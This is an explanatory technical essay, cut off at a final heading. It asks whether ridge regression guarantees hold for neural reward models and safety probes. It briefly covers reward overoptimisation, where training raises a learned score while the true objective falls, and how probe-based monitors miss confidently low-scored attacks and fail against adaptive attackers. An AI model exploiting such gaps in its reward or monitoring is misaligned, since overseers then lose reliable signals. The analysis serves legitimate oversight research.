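# Do the guarantees of regularised least squares hold for neural reward models and classifiers?

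## Least squares, reward models and classifiers

Regularised least squares, also known as ridge regression, fits a linear function to data by choosing the weights that minimise the average squared error on the training examples plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced ridge regression to statistics in 1970. The fitted weights have an exact formula, and theorems bound the error of the predictions on new data.

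AI developers also depend on reward models and safety classifiers. A reward model scores the outputs of a language model (a neural network that generates text) so that training can favour the better ones. A safety classifier flags dangerous requests or outputs. Both are usually neural networks that engineers fit by gradient descent to people's preferences or to class labels, so they don't meet the conditions under which the ridge theorems were proved. The question is how much of the theory still holds for these models, and which departures from its conditions make its guarantees fail.

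### Fitting a function to data

Training data are examples with known answers. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) uses six flats near Beihang University in Beijing, each with a floor area and a monthly rent. One is 60 square metres and rents for 4,900 yuan. The numbers that represent an input are its features, and the answer to predict is its label. Here the only feature is the floor area, and the label is the rent. Least squares gives the line rent = 82.6 × area + 228.4, which predicts a rent of about 1,880 yuan for a flat of 20 square metres.

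A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The line predicts 5,184 yuan for the 60-square-metre flat, which is off by 284 yuan, so its squared loss on that flat is about 80,900. The mean squared error is the average squared loss over all the training examples.

A closed-form solution is an exact formula for the weights that minimise the loss. Gradient descent instead starts from an arbitrary guess and repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For example, with a single weight θ, the loss (θ − 1)² is smallest at θ = 1 and has slope 2(θ − 1). Starting from θ = 0 with a step of a quarter of the slope, gradient descent goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. Wang and Ji note that gradient descent is certain to reach the lowest point only if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. On other losses it can settle in a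 dip that is not the deepest.

Overfitting happens when a model fits chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new data. Wang and Ji sample ten noisy points from a sine curve and fit a ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten adjustable weights. The polynomial passes through every point but swings wildly between them. With a hundred points instead of ten, the fitted polynomial follows the sine curve closely.

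The other common remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty that favours simpler fits. The unpenalised polynomial has weights as large as 285. When Wang and Ji add a moderate penalty on the absolute size of the weights, no weight exceeds 2 and the curve becomes smooth. If the penalty is too strong, the curve goes nearly flat and misses the pattern, so its strength needs tuning, usually on held-out data.

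Ridge regression penalises the squared size of the weights. Let X be the table of training features with one row per example, y the list of labels, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. With the normalisation of *More Than a Toy* (2022), a study of ridge regression on the features of real neural networks, the fitted weights are

w = (G + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy / n, where G = XᵀX / n.

G is the feature covariance, which describes how the features vary together in the training data, and I is the identity matrix. On the rent data, penalising only the slope, with λ = 10, lowers it from 82.6 to about 77.3 yuan per square metre.

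Kernel ridge regression does the same in a very large, even infinite, set of features. It never writes the features out. All it needs is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, for instance one that equals 1 for identical inputs and decays towards 0 as they move apart. The prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y,

where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples and k(x) lists the similarities between x and each of them. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of similarities to examples with known answers.

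A neural network also usually ends in a linear read-out much like the rent line, but its earlier layers compute the features from the raw input, and training adjusts those layers along with the read-out. The whole network has no closed-form solution and its loss is not convex, so in practice gradient descent and related methods are the only way to fit it.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for quality. The most direct way to build one is regression on ratings. Annotators grade each answer from 1 to 5, and the engineer fits the score to the grades by least squares, as with the rents. But Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers who collect such grades mostly keep only which of two answers got the higher one. Meta's Llama 2 team used the gap between grades as a margin in the loss, but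 the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains.

Comparisons are also easier to collect. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that asking users to write ideal answers is expensive and tiring, whereas most people can pick the better of two. To get from picks to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability of preferring answer A to answer B to the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

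P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Unlike a rent of 4,900 yuan, a reward of 4.9 has meaning only in comparison with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

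The standard way to build a reward model is to attach a small linear read-out to an existing language model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes at the end of the text. Sun and van der Schaar also describe a purely linear version, r = wᵀφ, in which φ is a list of features from a pre-trained network and only w is fitted. This version closely resembles ridge regression, but with a different loss. Training the standard version usually changes the underlying network as well as the read-out.

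### Classifiers and probes

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as harmful and benign. It typically produces a probability, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system acts. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Some reward models are effectively classifiers, such as the outcome reward models Lambert describes, which developers train with cross-entropy to predict whether a solution is correct.

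Safety classifiers come in two main forms. Some, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, are separate language models that take the text of prompts and outputs as input. Others are probes, which are much smaller classifiers, usually linear, fitted on the frozen internal activations of the model being monitored. The model already computes these activations when it runs, so a probe adds almost no computation.

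*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares probes of different sizes on activations from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.9 on the WildGuard test set, and a non-linear probe with 1.4 million parameters scored 88.2. The probes also did better than several general-purpose language models prompted to do the same job, though the experiments were preliminary.

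Probes are in commercial use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they look much like ordinary defensive security work. The best probes classified them about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the findings informed the monitoring of user-facing versions of Gemini.

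Reward models and safety classifiers are both fitted to a limited set of examples judged by people, then used to oversee language models on inputs those people never see. A reward model is used mostly during training. Developers freeze it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. A reward model can also filter out poor candidate answers at the time of use. A classifier or probe is used mainly in deployment. A mistake in a reward model becomes something the language model learns to do, while a mistake in a classifier or probe lets an attack through or blocks an innocent user.

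### Four meanings of "guarantee"

The word "guarantees" may mean any of four things, and a method can have one without the others.

The weakest guarantee is that the procedure finds the best available fit to the training data. Ridge regression has this guarantee because a formula gives its solution. An oversight signal fitted this way is reproducible, since an outside auditor with the same data, features and penalty will get the same weights. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Kramár and colleagues found that non-linear probes varied a good deal with the random starting point, and took advantage of this by training many and keeping those that did best on validation data. Still, a best fit can be a terrible model, as a ninth-degree polynomial through ten points can be even though it exactly minimises its loss.

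A prediction guarantee limits how much worse a model will do than the best function of its kind on new data from the same source as its training data. An overseer needs this guarantee because the signal is meant to score cases that no person has graded. Lambert reports that reward models are usually trained with only one pass over the preference data, to avoid overfitting.

A valid 95% interval contains the true value about 95% of the time. Ridge regression supplies such intervals if one assumes Gaussian noise in the labels and a Gaussian prior over the weights, because the ridge solution is then the centre of a full probability distribution. In oversight, a model's uncertainty determines when to get a second opinion. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide cases with extreme scores and sent those in between, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors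 than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. This arrangement requires the probe's mistakes to cluster in the middle band, but its scores need not be valid probabilities. Any attack that receives a confidently low score is missed, because it never reaches Gemini.

The last meaning, that predictions stay good where people actually use the model, matters most to an overseer. The rent line was fitted to flats of 45 to 78 square metres, so nothing in the data supports its prediction for a flat of 20. Kramár and colleagues met the same problem at scale when their probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Training directly on long prompts raised the cost more than tenfold. They had to design new probe architectures to handle long prompts, and even those did little against attackers who adapt to the probe.

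A model with low error on its original data source can have much higher error after a shift. Sun and van der Schaar cite a classic result on a system that learns to imitate an expert and makes mistakes at rate ε in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps, the best general bound on its mistakes grows as T²ε, because each mistake leads to situations the expert never showed. If the system trains on the situations it meets itself, the bound grows only as Tε. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, these bounds are 4 mistakes and 0.2 mistakes. The shift is harsher for reward models, because the language model in training moves towards whatever scores well. This can cause overoptimisation, which Lambert distinguishes from overfitting because the learned score really does rise while the true objective falls.

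### Five assumptions

The ridge theorems rest on assumptions that hold quite well for rents and poorly for learned oversight. Five of them matter most.

- Fixed features. Ridge regression takes its features as given before fitting starts. A network that trains all its layers changes its features as it learns. A probe does keep them frozen, but only for one version of the model: *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that such monitors depend on the internal geometry of a specific checkpoint, and that most earlier work evaluated them on the same model for which researchers had built them.
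- A unique minimum. With any positive λ, the ridge objective has exactly one lowest point. The loss of a neural network can have many dips and flat regions, and where training ends depends on where it began.
- Squared loss. The closed-form solution comes from the square. Bradley-Terry and cross-entropy losses have no such formula, even when the model is linear.
- Unbiased labels. The theory treats each label as the truth plus noise that averages out to zero. Human judgements need not behave this way. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing and can run in circles, according to *Lecture 8* of the course attached to Lambert's book. If annotators consistently favour confident-sounding answers, more data only makes the model better at reproducing the mistake.
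- An unchanged data distribution. The theorems promise good predictions on inputs from the same source as the training data. Attackers, longer prompts and the training of the language model itself all change the source.

Not every oversight signal violates all five assumptions. A linear probe fitted to frozen activations by ridge regression satisfies the first three by construction, but the problems with labels and data shift remain. A reward model trained end to end on preferences has those two problems and also violates the first three assumptions.

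## What ridge regression guarantees and what each guarantee assumes

The formula for the ridge weights holds under almost no assumptions about the data, but guarantees about new inputs require more. Some require only that the new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Others also require labels that are right on average, or noise with a particular distribution.

### The formula

The ridge objective is

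J(w) = ‖Xw − y‖² / n + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum the gradient is zero. The gradient of J is 2Xᵀ(Xw − y)/n + 2λw, and setting it to zero gives the normal equations:

(G + λI) w = Xᵀy / n.

Solving for w requires G + λI to have an inverse. G alone may not have one, for instance when there are more features than examples. The eigenvalues μ of G are the average squared sizes of the training inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, so none is negative. Adding λI raises each eigenvalue by λ, so with a positive penalty they are all at least λ. The inverse therefore exists, and w = (G + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy / n.

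The eigenvalues also determine how much the penalty shrinks the weights. Along a direction with eigenvalue μ, ridge multiplies the unpenalised weight by μ/(μ + λ). Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features, a strong one with eigenvalue 1 and a weak one with eigenvalue 0.01, so the weak feature is typically a tenth the size of the strong one. At λ = 0.1, ridge keeps 91% of the strong feature's weight but only 9% of the weak feature's. At λ = 0.001, it keeps 99.9% and 91% respectively.

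### The kernel form

Kernel ridge regression may have infinitely many features, in which case G is impossible to write down. We can avoid G because, by the representer theorem, the best weights are always a weighted sum of the training inputs, w = Xᵀa, with one coefficient in a for each example.

Any w is made up of a part that is such a sum and a part at right angles to every training input. The right-angled part doesn't change the predictions on the training data, so it can't reduce the error, but it makes w longer, which raises the penalty. The best w therefore has no right-angled part. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved the theorem for squared loss, and Bernhard Schölkopf, Ralf Herbrich and Alex Smola later extended it to any loss that depends only on the predictions at the training inputs.

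Putting w = Xᵀa into J leaves a problem with n unknowns. With K = XXᵀ, the table of similarities, the objective becomes

‖Ka − y‖² / n + λaᵀKa,

and a = (K + nλI)⁻¹y minimises it. The prediction for a new input is k(x)ᵀa, which is the kernel formula for ridge regression. The number of features has dropped out. The price is a system of n equations, which takes time roughly proportional to n³ to solve.

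With another loss, such as the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model, the solution is still a weighted sum of similarities, but no formula gives the coefficients. The proof assumes that the kernel stays the same throughout the fit.

### One minimum, from any start

J is quadratic, so it can be written exactly as

J(w) = J(ŵ) + (w − ŵ)ᵀ(G + λI)(w − ŵ),

where ŵ is the ridge solution. The last term is at least λ‖w − ŵ‖², so moving away from ŵ always raises the objective by at least λ times the squared distance. Mathematicians call such a function strongly convex. It has one lowest point and no flat stretches.

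Gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining error along each direction by 1 − 2η(μ + λ) at every step. If η is less than 1/(μ_max + λ), where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue, these factors all lie between −1 and 1, and the error shrinks to zero from any starting point. The penalty also affects how fast the error shrinks. In the two-feature example, if the step size brings the strong feature's weight to its final value in one step, the error in the weak feature's weight falls by 10% a step at λ = 0.1 and by 1.1% a step at λ = 0.001. Reducing that error a hundredfold takes about 44 steps at λ = 0.1 and 417 at λ = 0.001.

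Without a penalty, the weights that gradient descent reaches can depend on where it starts. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) covers least squares with more features than examples, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent never changes the part of the starting weights that is at right angles to the training inputs, so that part remains in the final model. Suppose one feature is zero in every training example and its weight starts at 5. The weight stays at 5, and a new input with a value of 1 for that feature gets 5 added to its score, though nothing in the training data supports this. Ridge drives the weight to zero. The weight is also zero in the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data perfectly, which unpenalised gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

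### The leave-one-out identity

An honest way to test a model on its own training data is to remove one example, refit on the rest and measure the error on the example left out. Doing this for every example appears to need n refits. For ridge regression a single fit is enough, because

yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹xᵢ / n.

Here f is the fit to all the data and f₋ᵢ is the fit without example i. The leverage hᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the prediction at xᵢ depends on that example's own label.

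To prove the identity, we replace the label yᵢ with f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) and refit on all n examples. This gives f₋ᵢ again, because f₋ᵢ was already the best fit to the other examples and makes no error on the altered one. Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, and changing yᵢ by δ changes the prediction at xᵢ by hᵢδ. So f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) + hᵢ(f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ), which rearranges to the identity. It is exact as long as the refit keeps the same total penalty nλ.

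The identity also holds without a penalty if there are fewer features than examples. The rent line from the earlier example has two fitted numbers, a slope and an intercept, and was fitted to six flats, so the leverages add up to 2 and average a third. If the flat of 60 square metres had average leverage, its training error of 284 yuan would become a leave-one-out error of 426 yuan. When a model fits its training data perfectly, every leverage is 1 and the identity gives zero divided by zero.

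Bousquet and Elisseeff show in *Stability and Generalization* (2002) that if the examples are independent draws from one source, the expected leave-one-out error on n examples equals the expected error, on new data from that source, of a model fitted to n − 1 examples. An engineer can therefore compute the leave-one-out error for many values of λ and keep the λ with the lowest error.

The identity can't reveal a mistake that all the labels share, because the label of the left-out example contains it too. Near-duplicates in the data also make the leave-one-out error look too small, because removing one copy leaves the other in the training set.

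### Stability

A learning method has uniform stability β if deleting any one example from any training set changes the loss on any input by at most β. Bousquet and Elisseeff consider methods that minimise an average convex loss plus λ times the squared length of the function in a kernel's feature space. They prove that

β ≤ s²κ² / (2λn),

where s is the steepest slope of the loss and κ² is the largest similarity of any input with itself.

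The proof uses strong convexity. Deleting one example changes the objective only by a term of order 1/n. λ controls how steeply the objective rises around its minimum, so this change can't move the minimum far. The fitted function moves by at most κs/(2λn), a prediction by at most κ²s/(2λn), and the loss by at most κ²s²/(2λn).

For ridge regression with labels between 0 and B, Bousquet and Elisseeff get β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn). This uses a slope of 2B for the squared loss, which is correct if the predictions also stay between 0 and B, but ridge regression doesn't guarantee that. The paper's general bound on the size of the predictions is κB/√λ, so when the penalty λ is small, the slope and therefore β can be much larger.

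Stability limits the gap between training error and error on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that

new error ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where M is the largest possible loss. The proof rests on McDiarmid's inequality: a quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent draws is very likely to be close to its average.

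This bound on the gap correctly shrinks with more data and a larger penalty, but its constants are too loose to certify most real models. Suppose the labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 10,000 examples, β is 0.002 but the bound is 0.995, which is almost useless because the loss can never exceed 1. With a million examples, the bound falls to 0.099. With 10,000 examples and a penalty ten times larger, it is 0.11, though the larger penalty may also raise the training error.

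The theorem covers any convex loss with a limited slope, not just squared loss. This includes the hinge loss of support vector machines, a standard type of linear or kernel classifier. The theorem is harder to apply when the loss counts wrong decisions, because deleting an example either flips a decision or doesn't, so β can only be 0 or 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff get round this with a loss that also treats correct decisions close to the threshold as partly wrong. They also point out that the approach can't work for methods that simply minimise training error, because a stable method must allow some errors on its training data.

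### Bias, variance and effective dimension

Stability concerns the gap between two errors. Calculating the error itself takes an assumption about the labels. Suppose each label is xᵢᵀw* plus noise, where w* is the true weight vector and the noise is independent across examples, averages zero and has variance σ². Putting these labels into the ridge formula gives the expected squared distance between the prediction and the truth, averaged over the training inputs:

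Σ μ w*² (λ/(μ + λ))² + (σ²/n) Σ (μ/(μ + λ))².

Both sums run over the eigenvalues, and w* in each term is the true weight along the corresponding eigenvector. The left sum is the squared bias, the error from shrinking the weights, and it doesn't depend on n. The right sum is the variance, the error from fitting noise.

An unpenalised fit with d features has a variance of σ²d/n. Ridge replaces d with the effective dimension, Σ(μ/(μ + λ))². Directions with eigenvalues μ far above λ count almost fully, and those far below it hardly count. In the two-feature example, the effective dimension is about 0.83 at λ = 0.1 and about 1.82 at λ = 0.001.

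The best penalty depends on the amount of data. When the two true weights and the noise variance are all 1, the expected error with 20 examples is 0.058 at λ = 0.1 and 0.091 at λ = 0.001, so the larger penalty gives the lower error. With 100 examples, the errors are 0.025 and 0.018, so the smaller penalty does better.

Ridge's error also depends on the true weights. If the weak feature's true weight is 10, it accounts for as much of the variation in the labels as a strong feature with a weight of 1. At λ = 0.1, ridge misses 83% of the variation due to the weak feature, however many examples there are. A safety classifier could have this problem if the feature that identifies an attack hardly varies in its training data.

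Many papers define effective dimension without the square, as Σ μ/(μ + λ), which equals the sum of the leverages. This version is never smaller than the squared one. In the two-feature example it is 1.00 at λ = 0.1 and 1.91 at λ = 0.001.

The calculation above tests the model on its training inputs. On new inputs, according to *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023), the fit behaves as if its penalty were some λ′ at least as large as λ, and the bias is multiplied by 1/(1 − d₂/n), where d₂ is the version of the effective dimension with the square, computed at λ′. This factor adds about 2% to the bias if d₂ is 1.82 and n is 100. It doubles the bias if d₂ is half of n, and it grows without limit as d₂ approaches n.

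### Optimal rates for kernels

With infinitely many features, ridge regression is still consistent. As the data grow and the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate, its error approaches the lowest error available to any function in the kernel's class. But no single rate of convergence holds for every data distribution, so guaranteeing a rate requires further conditions.

Caponnetto and De Vito, in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, published in 2007, use two:

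- The capacity condition is that the i-th eigenvalue falls in proportion to i⁻ᵇ, for some b above 1. A larger b means that fewer directions matter.
- The source condition is that the target's weight along a direction with eigenvalue μ is μ^((c−1)/2) times a coefficient, where c is between 1 and 2 and the squared coefficients have a bounded sum. A larger c means that the target sits more in the strong directions.

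They also assume independent examples from one source, a bounded kernel, a best function that belongs to the kernel's class, and noise without heavy tails, such as Gaussian or bounded noise. For c above 1, if λ is set to n^(−b/(bc+1)), the excess error over that best function is of order

n^(−bc/(bc+1)).

The rate comes from balancing bias against variance. Under the source condition, the squared bias is at most of order λᶜ. Under the capacity condition, the effective dimension is at most of order λ^(−1/b), so the variance is at most of order λ^(−1/b)/n. Setting the two bounds equal gives the λ above.

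For example, with b = 2 and c = 2 the error falls as n^(−0.8), so a tenfold reduction takes about 18 times as much data. With b = 2 and c just above 1, the rate is close to n^(−2/3), and the same reduction takes about 32 times as much. With finitely many features the error falls as 1/n, so ten times the data is enough.

No other method can have a better rate over the whole class of problems that meet these conditions. Caponnetto and De Vito prove this by constructing a large family of targets that differ appreciably but produce almost indistinguishable data, so any method must confuse some of them. The worst target in this argument could change with the sample size, so they add a bound for fixed targets, which comes arbitrarily close to the same rate.

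*Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)* (Sutherland, 2017) corrects the constant in the original proof's bound on the effective dimension. If the eigenvalues are 0.1/i² and λ = 0.001, the unsquared effective dimension is about 15.2. The original bound gives 6.3, which is too low, and the corrected one gives 15.7. The original bound had the right dependence on λ, so the error does not change the rate.

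*Optimal Rates for Regularized Least Squares Regression*, by Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, later relaxed the conditions and proved optimal rates that don't depend on the exponent of the penalty, so squaring the size is not special here. According to *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design* (2022), the known bound on the bias of ridge improves no further than λ², even for more favourable targets that satisfy a stronger source condition than c = 2.

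The main practical difficulty is that b depends on the input distribution, which is usually unknown. *Optimal Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares with a Fourier Capacity Condition* (2022) replaces the eigenvalue condition with one that depends on the kernel alone. Practitioners can instead choose λ by leave-one-out or held-out error.

The target in all of these theorems is the average label for each input, or the function in the kernel's class closest to that average. If the labels are systematically wrong, kernel ridge regression therefore learns the error at the same optimal rate.

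### The uncertainty of a prediction

The 95% intervals from the introduction rest on two assumptions: the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and, before seeing any data, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/(nλ). The negative logarithm of the probability of w given the data is then nJ(w)/(2σ²) plus a constant. This is quadratic, so the distribution is Gaussian, with the ridge solution at its centre and covariance (σ²/n)(G + λI)⁻¹. The standard deviation of the prediction at x is therefore

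σ √( xᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹x / n ).

For a training example, this is σ times the square root of its leverage.

In the two-feature example with λ = 0.1, the quantity xᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹x for an input of length 1 is 0.91 along the strong feature and 9.09 along the weak one. With σ = 1 and 100 examples, the corresponding standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.30. A length of 1 is about ten times the weak feature's usual size, so the formula correctly gives a wider interval to an unfamiliar input. Before any data, the standard deviation was 0.32 in both directions, so the 100 examples reduced it substantially along the strong feature and very little along the weak one.

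The intervals can be wrong if the assumed distribution of the weights is wrong. Suppose again that the weak feature's true weight is 10. At λ = 0.1, ridge will typically estimate it at about 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.5. This interval excludes the true weight because a weight of 10 was almost impossible under the assumed distribution. At λ = 0.001, the typical estimate is 9.1 and the interval runs from 7.2 to 11.0, which includes 10. The width of the intervals also depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so the intervals stay just as narrow if the relation between inputs and labels changes.

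### Perfect fits, benign and otherwise

Several of these guarantees weaken or disappear as λ goes to zero. The stability bound, for instance, grows without limit. Yet some models that fit their training data perfectly, including the noise, still predict well. Lafon and Thomas give the example of the image classifier AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images.

*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) calculates the exact error of the minimum-norm solution to linear regression when the number of features d and the number of examples n are both large. Label noise of variance σ² adds σ²d/(n − d) to the error if d is below n, and σ²n/(d − n) if d is above n. With 1,000 examples, the added error is σ² for 500 features, 99σ² for 990, 100σ² for 1,010, σ² for 2,000 and 0.11σ² for 10,000.

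The peak arises because, with as many features as examples, only one set of weights fits the data perfectly. Some eigenvalues of G are then close to zero, and dividing by them turns a little noise into very large weights, as happened with the ninth-degree polynomial through ten points. With many more features, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the shortest of them spreads the noise thinly over many directions, so a new input picks up little of it. As features are added, the error therefore falls, rises to a peak near d = n and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

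Having many features has its own cost. If all the features are equally strong, the minimum-norm solution misses a fraction 1 − n/d of the true signal, so with ten times as many features as examples it misses 90%. Li and Sonthalia sort the outcomes by the limit of the excess error as d/n grows:

- benign, if it goes to zero
- tempered, if it settles at some positive value
- catastrophic, if it grows without limit.

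Equally strong features give tempered overfitting. Benign overfitting requires inputs that vary far more along some directions than others, and a true weight vector that lies in the strong directions. Li and Sonthalia study the case of one strong direction among many weak ones. If the strong direction has as much variance as all the others combined and the true weight vector lies entirely along it, overfitting is benign. If its variance is only about d/n times that of each weak direction and the true weight vector lies along it, the error grows in proportion to d/n. This is catastrophic overfitting, and it can be worse than having no strong direction. They also find that overfitting is never benign if the labels depend on the strong and weak parts of the input in different ways, so that no linear function of the whole input is correct. The error can then peak near d = n even without label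 noise.

A tuned penalty removes the peak. A tiny penalty gives almost the minimum-norm solution and a huge one gives predictions close to zero, so the best penalty is at least as good as either. For equally strong features of variance 1, the best λ is d/n times the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. With this penalty, the assumed spread of the weights matches their true size, so the squared uncertainty formula, averaged over new inputs, equals the model's real error. The table gives the excess error in units of the noise variance, for equal signal and noise variances.

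| Features per example (d/n) | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The penalty makes a large difference near d = n but little difference at d = 10n, where there is too little data for any method to learn much.

A perfect fit with many features is already partly regularised. *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* calls the increase from λ to λ′ self-induced regularisation, and it occurs even when λ is zero. With twice as many equally strong features as examples, the unpenalised fit behaves as if λ′ were 1. The bias formula then gives a loss of half the signal, which agrees with Li and Sonthalia. This regularisation depends on the features and the sample size, so nobody can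 tune it separately as they can λ.

### What each proof uses

The table shows which of four assumptions from the introduction each guarantee needs. It leaves out the fifth, a unique minimum, which follows from fixed features, a convex loss and a positive λ.

| Guarantee | Fixed features | Squared loss | Labels right on average | New inputs from the same source | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
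| Exact formula | Yes | Yes | No | No | λ > 0 |
| Solution is a weighted sum of similarities | Yes | No | No | No | Penalty grows with the length of the weights |
| One minimum, reached from any start | Yes | No, any smooth convex loss | No | No | λ > 0 and small enough steps |
| Leave-one-out identity | Yes | Yes | No | Only for estimating error on new data | Same total penalty in the refit; independent examples for estimating new error |
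| Stability bound | Yes | No, any convex loss of limited slope | No, but it bounds error against the labels, not the truth | Yes | λ > 0, bounded kernel, independent examples |
| Bias, variance and effective dimension | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Linear truth, independent noise of equal variance |
| Optimal kernel rates | Yes | Yes | Only if the target is the truth and not the average label | Yes | Source and capacity conditions, light-tailed noise, λ matched to b and c |
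| Uncertainty of a prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the same true weights still apply | Gaussian noise, and Gaussian weights of the assumed size |
| Benign overfitting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few strong directions that contain the truth, and many weak ones |

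## When gradient descent on a wide network becomes kernel regression

Every guarantee in the table above assumes fixed features, but training a network end to end changes its features. The strongest case for applying the ridge theorems to neural networks comes from wide networks. If each layer has enough units, the network can fit the data with only a slight change to each weight. The features then stay almost the same, and gradient descent on the whole network gives nearly the same predictions as kernel regression.

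### A network as a linear model

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and θ₀ their random initial values. For small changes in the weights, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + φ(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where f₀ is the network's output before training and φ(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side can be a very complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ − θ₀. It is therefore a linear model of the kind that ridge regression fits, with one feature for every weight in the network. The feature measures how much the output for x changes when that weight changes. It is fixed from the moment the engineer draws the initial weights.

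Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the kernel of this linear model in 2018 and named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′).

The NTK, k(x, x′), measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. If k(x, x′) is large, a step that raises the output for x′ also raises the output for x.

A simple example is a network with one input, always equal to 1, and m hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight b and then by an outgoing weight a, and the output is the sum over all units divided by √m. Every unit starts with a = 1, while b starts at 1 for half of the units and −1 for the other half, so the output starts at 0. The output's gradient with respect to a unit's a is b/√m, and its gradient with respect to that unit's b is a/√m. The NTK of the input with itself is therefore the average of a² + b² over the units,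 which is 2 at the start.

### Training under squared loss

The mathematics is simplest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Take half the mean squared error as the loss and let rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the residual on example i. The weights move at the rate

dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ).

The output for any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)ᵀ dθ/dt, so

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) rᵢ,

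with the NTK computed at the current weights. This equation is exact for a network of any size. A different loss only replaces rᵢ with the slope of that loss.

Now suppose that the kernel doesn't change during training. The residuals on the training data then obey dr/dt = −Kr/n, and the solution is

r(t) = exp(−Kt/n) r(0).

K/n and the feature covariance G have the same nonzero eigenvalues μ. Along an eigenvector of K/n with eigenvalue μ, the residual shrinks by a factor of e^(−μt). Many papers omit the 1/n and write exp(−Kt), which only changes the unit of time.

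St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the prediction for a new input at any time t. In the notation used here it is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − exp(−Kt/n))(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀(X) lists the initial outputs on the training inputs. As t grows, the exponential vanishes and leaves kernel regression without a penalty, fitted to the gap between the labels and the initial outputs. The formula needs K to be invertible. For networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, K is invertible as long as no two training inputs are multiples of each other.

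The ridge guarantee of a unique solution holds only for a given random start, because the trained network's predictions depend on its initial output f₀. Two networks with different starts both fit the training data perfectly, but at a new input x each prediction includes its own extra term, f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀(X). An engineer can remove this term by subtracting the initial output from the network throughout training. Infinitely wide networks then agree whatever their random start.

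The uncertainty formula for ridge transfers less well. It assumes that, before training, the model's outputs covary according to the same kernel that governs the fit. But Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the outputs of a wide network at random initialisation follow a different kernel, the neural network Gaussian process kernel. The disagreement between several trained networks therefore does not give a valid 95% interval, even at infinite width. The two kernels are the same only if the engineer trains just the last layer.

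### Why the kernel stays almost constant

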